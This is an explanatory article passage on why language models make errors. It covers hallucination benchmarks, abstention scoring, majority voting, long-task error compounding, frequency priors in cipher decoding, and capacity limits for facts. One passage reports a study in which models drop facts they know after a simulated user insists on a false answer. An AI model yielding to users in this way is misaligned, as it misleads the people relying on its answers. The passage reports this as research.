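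The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, so Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. One model can then do well at every threshold by abstaining more as the threshold rises, whereas without a stated threshold some users would prefer a model that abstains often and others one that rarely does. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, and they leave open whether existing models have it. Some human exams have also penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

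None of this works if the model's confidence is far from its actual accuracy. Suppose the model in the table were 95% confident on the last 30 questions too, but got only 20% right. A threshold of 75% would then let through another 24 errors.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented items. The models abstained more often on the invented items. Fan and colleagues suspect that models guess about the obscure items because the training data contains a few traces of them, whereas it contains none of the invented ones. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

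### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests both a model's factual recall and its ability to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%.

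The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and abstentions. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the first version, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave a wrong answer to 86% of the 43% of questions it failed to get right, or about 37% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%.

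The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, shows that leading models strike different balances between giving more correct answers and making fewer errors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, more than four times Carbon's share. Its hallucination rate would then be about 69%. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable close to zero.

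Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the page, at 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A very low hallucination rate may therefore come with many unanswered questions.

Models have nonetheless improved at both at once. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored slightly above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. The rise to 54 can't be due to easier questions, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original.

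### Looking things up

A model with a search tool can read a relevant page before it answers, so it doesn't have to rely on what its parameters have stored. Developers call this retrieval. With it, a model can correctly answer almost all short questions whose answers are well documented. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search correctly answers 95.1% of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are thought to be faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

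HalluHard is designed to be harder. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions to each, making a three-turn conversation. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge, based on GPT-5 mini, then searches for the source, reads its full text where possible and decides whether it supports the claim.

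A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. Checking only that the source exists would miss the second kind of error. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three fields and all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for two models, with and without web search.

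| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two cells, but the increases could easily be due to chance. With 600 programming responses per setting, a difference of 3.3 points is not much more than one standard error. Anthropic has since released several newer Opus models, so these figures are for the systems of early 2026.

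Search reduced faulty references proportionally more than it reduced unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell by about four fifths for both models, from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell by about two thirds for Opus 4.5, from 83.9% to 29.5%, but by less than a third for GPT-5.2, from 73.8% to 51.6%.

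At least three quarters of the hallucinated claims that Opus still made on these questions therefore had a sound reference. This kind of error is arguably worse for the reader, who has to read the source to find the problem. One cause, according to Fan and colleagues, is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they cited papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which probably explains part of the gap between them. If so, better tools for reading documents should remove some of these errors without any change to the model.

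HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The judge is also fallible. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students on just over 120 claims. It matched the students' agreed verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

The 30% on HalluHard is also not comparable with the 11% that Gemini 4 Carbon scored on AA-Omniscience, because the two benchmarks use different denominators. HalluHard divides by the claims that a model made and the judge could check, or, for programming, by whole responses. A question the model declines doesn't count towards the claim-based rate, whereas on AA-Omniscience it enlarges the denominator and lowers the rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 single-claim questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30.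 Its error rate is 10% of all questions, 14% of the claims it made, and 25% of the questions it didn't get right.

Search also doesn't solve the scoring problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers still rewards guessing.

### Asking several times

Another remedy is to ask more than once and take the majority answer. If each answer has an error rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the probability that at least two out of three are wrong is

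$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99+0.01^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. Three answers would then remove 97% of the errors, which is a very good return for three times the cost.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose half of the 1% comes from questions the model gets wrong every time, like the letter count in "DEEPSEEK", and the other half is random. Voting almost eliminates the random half but leaves the rest, so the error rate falls only to about 0.51%. Voting raises the error rate on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. If it gives that answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

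How far voting can lower the error rate thus depends on how a model's errors divide into bias and variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured this for several models from 2025 in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but their method also applies to ordinary mistakes. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question from each model and calculated the share of total error due to variance.

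For the average of $E$ independent answers, the theory gives

$$\text{average error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{E}.$$

Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and, in groups of up to 32 answers, averaged the probabilities the model gave each option. The variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. If bias and variance each made up half of the error at the start, averaging 32 answers would cut the total by 48%, and averaging more could not cut it by more than 50%.

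The share of error due to variance was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, which also tend to be harder. Among answers to the same question, it was also higher for the longer ones, though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Averaging should therefore remove a larger fraction of the error on problems that need long reasoning. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower share of variance on easy questions, so a larger share of their remaining errors there were consistent ones that voting can't correct. On the hardest questions, the variance share stayed level or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy.

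Using a different model for the second opinion reduces shared errors less than one would hope, because models from different developers learn from similar text. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found that the errors of large models become more alike as the models improve.

The same concern applies to a checker, meaning a model or program that accepts or rejects an answer. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a checker rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Then 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong, and somebody has to deal with the 12.5% of all answers that were rejected. If the checker tends to make the same errors as the model and rejects only 20% of the wrong answers, 8.6% of the accepted answers are wrong.

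A good checker can pick out a right answer even when a wrong one is more common, whereas voting always picks the most common answer. In Epoch's repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a perfect checker would have raised the score from 29% to 46%, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once.

Longer reasoning lets a model check its own work, but the results are uneven. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Opus 4.5 also wrote more at higher effort, and the judge checked 1,454 claims at high effort compared with 1,184 at low effort. The number of hallucinated claims therefore rose from about 550 to about 650, even though the rate fell slightly.

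### Errors over a long task

An error rate that is acceptable for a single answer can be too high for a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds with a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, the error rate per step has to fall to about 0.05%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the whole task.

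Real tasks can break these assumptions in either direction. In the HalluHard conversations about law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, which suggests the models were building on their own mistakes. In the programming conversations the rate fell, because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A programmer, or a model that can run its code, may also notice an error and repair it, in which case the error doesn't make the task fail.

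*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the strict version of the problem, where no error is allowed, and solves it for one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, reasoning models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, at most 63 moves, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

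Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned one move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. No call had to read through thousands of earlier moves, so the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. Small models without reasoning did roughly as well as more advanced ones, and the team chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because it would be the cheapest of the commercial models to run.

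They then sampled several answers for every move until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has a probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong one wins. The winner always has exactly $k$ more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is $\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with a probability of

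$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k},$$

and raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a flawless run. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead in votes | Flawless run with 1% error per answer | Flawless run with 0.1% error per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

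The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains affordable at a million steps. This requires small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, a fully correct sequence would be so rare that collecting enough matching ones would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error when an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had tested 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. Over the million moves, however, the errors were not completely independent. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

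Discarding suspicious answers helped reduce these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and bad formatting was also a sign of faulty reasoning. The system discarded both kinds of answer and requested new ones. When Meyerson and colleagues instead repaired the formatting and allowed long answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

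The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve it, and they supplied the strategy themselves, so the experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan but not whether they can find one. The method works only if someone can divide the task into small steps in advance and describe everything relevant to each step in a short prompt. At every step, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one, because one step that the model consistently gets wrong is enough to ruin a million-step solution. It must also be possible to tell when two answers agree, which is trivial for a move in a puzzle but much harder for a paragraph of legal argument.

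Applying fixed rules to a large number of separate records might meet these conditions. Research, design and most writing don't, because working out the next step is a large part of the work. Meyerson and colleagues had models divide up long multiplications themselves in preliminary experiments, with promising results. But they leave open which important problems can be split this way.

A further difficulty, which Hägele and colleagues raise, is that an agent acting in the world usually can't return to the starting point and try again. It can still vote on each action before taking it, as the puzzle system did, but only if the right action can be worked out from the current situation. If the agent can find out only by acting, it gets the information it needs for the vote after it has already made the error.

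## Why are models less accurate on rare tasks and rare answers?

A majority vote fails when a model's most probable answer is wrong, which can happen because the wrong answer is more common in text than the right one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such errors from the fact that developers train language models to predict the next word (autoregression). They argued that how common a piece of text is should affect a model's accuracy even when the model is counting letters or decoding a message, where the input fully determines the answer.

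They predicted that models would do better on tasks that often appear in text than on equally simple tasks that rarely do. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is. These predictions are about what is harder for a model, not what is impossible.

### How a common word can beat the right one

Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the evidence favours a rare word over a common one by 20 to 1. The common word is 1,000 times as frequent in text. By Bayes' rule,

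$$\frac{P(\text{common}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{rare}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{1}{20}\times 1000=50.$$

The model therefore prefers the wrong word by 50 to 1, which is far too large a margin for voting to correct.

Word frequency would not matter if the model could read the cipher perfectly, because only one word fits the encoded letters. McCoy and colleagues point out that a trained model is unlikely to have learned this relationship perfectly, so other words keep some probability. Small imperfections can be enough. The words "owl" and "own" differ in one letter. Suppose a model misreads a letter with probability $\varepsilon$ and is equally likely to take it for any of the 25 others. When it reads the last letter as "l", the evidence favours "owl" over "own" by

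$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon/25}=\frac{25(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

to 1. With a misreading rate of 1%, that is 2,475 to 1, which outweighs a frequency ratio of 1,000 to 1. With a rate of 5% it is only 475 to 1, and "own" wins by about 2 to 1. A word that differs from its common neighbour in two letters is much safer, since the two letters together give evidence of about 226,000 to 1 even at the 5% rate.

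McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem models are trained to solve can be written this way, not that models carry out this calculation internally. This formulation also suggests why models are especially inaccurate when both the task and the answer are rare. A model that has seen few examples of a task uses the evidence less reliably, so the prior has more influence on its answer.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

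McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023, on eleven tasks, including reversing a list of words, counting, multiplying and giving people's birthdays. The most informative task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, on internet forums to hide puzzle hints from those who don't want them. A shift of 2 works the same way, but people rarely use it.

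To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 without an error, but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

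In another test, they changed one word in each original sentence. The bridge sentence, for example, ended in "owl" instead of "own", but GPT-4 decoded the word as "own". Both models wrote the original sentence more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence than the fall from 51% to 13%, because the theory predicted which wrong answer the models would give.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of similar tasks.

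| Task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

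In the first four rows, the first version is much more common in text. The first calculation in the third row, for example, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control. McCoy and colleagues found mentions of ascending and descending order about equally often in a large collection of web text, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

Difficulty may explain some of these gaps, since people also find reverse alphabetical order harder, for instance. But difficulty can't explain the cipher results. GPT-4 decoded 76% of sentences with a shift of 3, yet its accuracy was below 3% with a shift of 2, which takes less counting, and with every other shift except 1 and 13. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift in the web text. That text may differ from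 GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, so it usually had the spelling available. This makes it less likely that its errors come from a lack of access to individual letters, the problem behind the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for shuffled ones. For reversing words, forming acronyms and writing Pig Latin, a word game that rearranges the letters of English words, the probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy. Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, since 13 is half of 26, yet GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary sentences was 51% for decoding, where the output is English, and only 21% for encoding, where the input is English.

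### When little or no evidence is left

GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and some of its answers had almost nothing to do with the message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model that can extract little evidence from the input produces text that is probable regardless of the input.

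However, context can make a model choose a rarer word over a more common one. GPT-4 once gave "decryption" when the correct decoding was the more common word "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, which made related words more probable in the answer.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced each one. Every model favoured certain shifts, although a random string gives no reason to choose one over another. Google's Gemma 3 4B concentrated on one shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect to the shift of 3 in the traditional Caesar cipher. The test can't distinguish an expectation about ciphers from a general tendency to output certain numbers.

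### Right letters, wrong word

The owl example assumes that the model misreads letters, but a model can also read every letter correctly and still write the wrong word. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to decode a word one letter at a time. The model correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l and then answered "infield".

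*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar example from OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the correct decoding was the nonsense word "rakibo". GPT-4o worked through the letters correctly but wrote "ranker".

In these cases the evidence was already in the model's own text, so the prior should have had no influence. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of reducing that influence. One was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, worded slightly differently for ciphers. The other was to fine-tune a single layer of the network, which means giving it a short round of extra training. They tested the fine-tuned model only on answers that had not appeared in that training.

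| Task | Original Llama 3 8B | With the added instruction | After fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The instruction contains no information about the right answer, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model already had much of the ability these tasks require. The gain on the cipher is small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning helped far more, but that improvement is weaker evidence of existing ability because fine-tuning may also have taught the model the task. Before fine-tuning, the model counted accurately mainly when the answer was a round number, whereas afterwards its accuracy depended on the length of the list.

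### Facts that models have rarely read

McCoy and colleagues tested models' memory for arbitrary facts by asking for the birthdays of public figures, sorted into four groups by how often their names appear online. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of people in the most-mentioned group and 23% in the least-mentioned group. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99% and 9%.

Wikipedia lists all of these birthdays, so both models had probably read most of them. These results therefore go beyond the singleton bound and suggest that models also get many dates wrong that they have read too few times to store reliably.

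A model's recall of a stored fact can also depend on the conversation and the wording. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested mostly small open models on questions that each model had already answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user insisted on a false answer until the model accepted it. Asked again with the whole conversation still in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly. It answered 42 correctly when a neutral conversation replaced the original, so it had not lost the facts.

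The wording of the user's false correction also affected how often models accepted it. The evidence that the wording of the question matters is weaker. In a test with milder disagreement, the same model answered 24 of 47 questions correctly as originally worded and 29 when they were reworded, a difference that could easily be chance. However, Dutta and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 that found that rephrasing a question changes which facts a model gives.

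### Do reasoning models still have this problem?

Writing out intermediate steps should help with tasks like these, because each step is simple. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Accuracy improved most on the rare versions of tasks. The model formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. When the answers were ordinary sentences, it was about as accurate with a cipher shift of 12 as with 13.

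o1 was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. On the cipher task, its accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. The difference between common and rare tasks also returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When the sentences were improbable, o1 decoded them more accurately with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

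On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 also tended to write more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. It wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got almost all of both right. Tasks with equal accuracy can therefore differ in difficulty, and the harder ones take more time and computing. But for three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 wrote almost the same amount of reasoning for both.

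The evidence from later reasoning models is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark that tests reasoning models among others, reports that models generally decrypt familiar text such as Shakespeare quotations better than private data such as names and addresses, and attributes this to linguistic priors. But the models may also have memorised the quotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate a preference for probable English.

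*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, on 80 programming problems in common and obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with several attempts and feedback on its errors. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labelled Python and 2,028 labelled Brainfuck, an obscure language with only eight commands.

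The inventors of these languages made them hard to use on purpose, so rarity is not the only difference. The scores don't follow rarity closely either. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86 labelled projects. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of rarity much less well than one between two shifts of the same cipher.

The best models can now avoid most of these failures if they have tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could edit files, run their code any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. Across four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker models still did badly. Kimi K2.5, for example, solved 11.3%.

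With tools, the two strongest models often wrote a program in Python, a common language, to generate the code they needed in Brainfuck or Befunge-98. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this and the models had to write the rare language directly, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. McCoy and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that running Python code might overcome the effects of probability.

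### When it is right to prefer the probable answer

Preferring common answers often reduces errors. Suppose the model that misreads 5% of letters decodes 1,000 messages containing "own" and one containing "owl". If it writes "owl" whenever it reads the last letter as "l", it will make this mistake in about two of the 1,000 messages containing "own". If it always writes "own", it makes only one error. A model that misreads letters can therefore make fewer errors by ignoring the rare word, as long as the words occur in their usual proportions.

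As with the mushrooms in the second wood, the same policy fails when the proportions change. In a book about birds where the two words are equally common, a model that always writes "own" would be wrong half the time, while one that relies on the letter would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

The prior also becomes less useful as a model reads more accurately. Word frequency doesn't help a model that makes no reading errors, and a short conventional program can decode a shift cipher perfectly. Preferring the common word is therefore best only when a model can't read the message more reliably. Unreliable reading doesn't justify Llama 3's answer of "infield", since it had already listed the right letters.

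McCoy and colleagues note that changing an improbable word to a probable one is useful for correcting typing errors. The same change is a mistake when someone wants an exact quotation, and it may also contribute to errors on altered versions of well-known puzzles.

The right answer to a question is sometimes not the most probable option. Cheng and colleagues also tested their three models on questions about social groups where the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". On questions about age, Gemma 3 4B gave "unknown" a low probability and favoured the answer that matched the stereotype. Even an accurate statistic about an age group would not show which person in a story did something.

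The best choice also depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose a patient's symptoms make a harmless condition 50 times as probable as a dangerous one. Answering "harmless" gives the lowest error rate, but treating the patient for the dangerous condition is the better decision if missing it would do more than 50 times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't have it.

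## How does learning many tasks lower accuracy on one of them?

A model may use the same parameters for a rare task and for much more common ones. Because the rare task has few training examples, training may produce parameter values that suit the common tasks but lower accuracy on the rare one. This loss of accuracy is called interference, or negative transfer.

The simplest example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, that outputs $\theta$ whatever the question. The right output is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, so the squared errors are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. If A makes up 90% of the training data, training minimises

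$$0.9(\theta-1)^2+0.1(\theta+1)^2.$$

The slope of this loss is $2\theta-1.6$, which is zero at the best compromise, $\theta=0.8$. The loss there is 0.04 on A and 3.24 on B, while a specialist trained only on B would have zero loss. More data in the same proportions would not change the compromise.

If the model has a second parameter and a signal that identifies the task, it can set one parameter to 1 for A and the other to −1 for B, and both losses fall to zero. The smaller model's extra loss from learning both tasks therefore came from its limited capacity, not from the number of tasks as such.

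### Conflicting gradients

At $\theta=0.8$, a gradient descent step for A alone would raise $\theta$, and a step for B alone would lower it. Weighted by each task's share, the two slopes are −0.36 and +0.36, so they cancel and training stops. At $\theta=3$, a step for either task would lower $\theta$. Steps for two tasks can therefore move $\theta$ in the same direction early in training and in opposite directions later.

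When a model has many parameters, researchers compare two tasks by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way. If the cosine is 0, a small gradient step that improves one task has almost no effect on the other, and if it is negative, the step makes the other task worse.

The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) names conflicting gradients and competition for capacity as causes of negative transfer. These two causes can be the same problem. In the one-parameter model, the gradients conflict because there is only one parameter to adjust, and adding a second removes the conflict.

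Training on one kind of problem can also lower accuracy on another when each kind needs a different strategy. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Suppose a model uses strategy A or B with equal probability whatever the problem, and each strategy solves only its own kind of problem. The model then solves half of each kind. If training mostly on A problems raises the probability of strategy A to 90%, accuracy on B problems falls to 10%. The chance of solving a B problem at least once in ten attempts falls from 99.9% to 65%.

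The paper proves that training must make the model worse at some problems if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. This decline isn't guaranteed if each strategy is merely the best at some problems. Suppose a model uses A, B and a third strategy equally often, and the third solves 90% of both kinds of problem. The model then solves 63% of each kind. If training shifts it entirely to the third strategy, it solves 90% of each, even though A and B are still better on their own problems. A model could also avoid the decline by recognising the kind of problem and choosing its strategy accordingly.

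### When tasks help each other

Sharing parameters can also improve accuracy. In the first example, the answer to B is always the negative of the answer to A. If the signal is +1 for A and −1 for B, a model that multiplies its single parameter $\theta$ by the signal solves both tasks with $\theta=1$, and every example of A also helps it learn B.

Most related tasks are only partly alike. Suppose a model has to estimate one number for each of two tasks from noisy examples, where the noise has a variance of 1 and the true numbers differ by 0.2. With $n$ examples per task, separate estimates have an expected squared error of $1/n$. A single estimate from the pooled examples has half the variance, but it is off by 0.1 for each task, so its expected squared error is

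$$0.1^2+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

With 10 examples per task, pooling reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.06. With 1,000 examples, it raises the error from 0.001 to 0.0105. Pooling makes no difference at 50 examples. It therefore tends to help tasks with little data and hurt those with plenty, unless the model has enough capacity to learn how the tasks differ as well as what they have in common.

For *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained models of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, but adding more lowered accuracy on all of them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this the "curse of multilinguality". A wider model trained on 30 languages did about as well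 as the original one trained on 7, which suggests that limited capacity was one cause.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to hundreds of multilingual training runs to predict a model's loss from its size, its data and its number of languages. They estimate that doubling the number of languages without raising the loss requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Going from 10 to 80 languages would then require a model about 1.6 times as large and 4.6 times as much text.

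That is only 57% as much text per language as before, so the languages must be helping each other. But the model also has to grow, so they still compete for capacity. On these estimates, the penalty for adding a language is fairly modest.

### Room for facts

Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no shared structure to exploit, so each one takes up additional capacity.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimated from experiments with invented biographies that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3.6 bits, using models trained on random strings. The studies measured different kinds of content, so their estimates don't necessarily conflict.

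Storing a birthday as one of 365 dates takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most 235 million birthdays, even if it stored nothing else and the names took up no space.

When a model has a fixed limit like this, learning one subject can leave less room for another. Suppose a model can store a million facts and a subject contains 800,000. A model that learns only this subject can store all of them. If it must also learn a second subject of the same size and treats both equally, it can store only 62.5% of each. A model 1.6 times as large could store both subjects in full.

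Evidence from existing models supports the link between size and stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper by Bojie Li, estimates the size of closed models from how well they answer 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined the paper and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code rounded negative scores up to zero although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust either figure.

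The relationship behind those estimates was more reliable. Among open models, size explained between 78% and 92% of the variation in scores, depending on the method. At a given size, models released up to April 2026 were no better at recalling rare facts than models from 2023, and this result held in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. Over the same period, models of a given size became much better at programming and other tests of procedure. A likely reason is that a model can use one stored procedure for many problems, but has to store each rare fact separately.

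These comparisons are between models of different sizes, so they don't directly show that teaching a model one subject pushes out another. Testing that would require training models of the same size on different numbers of subjects.

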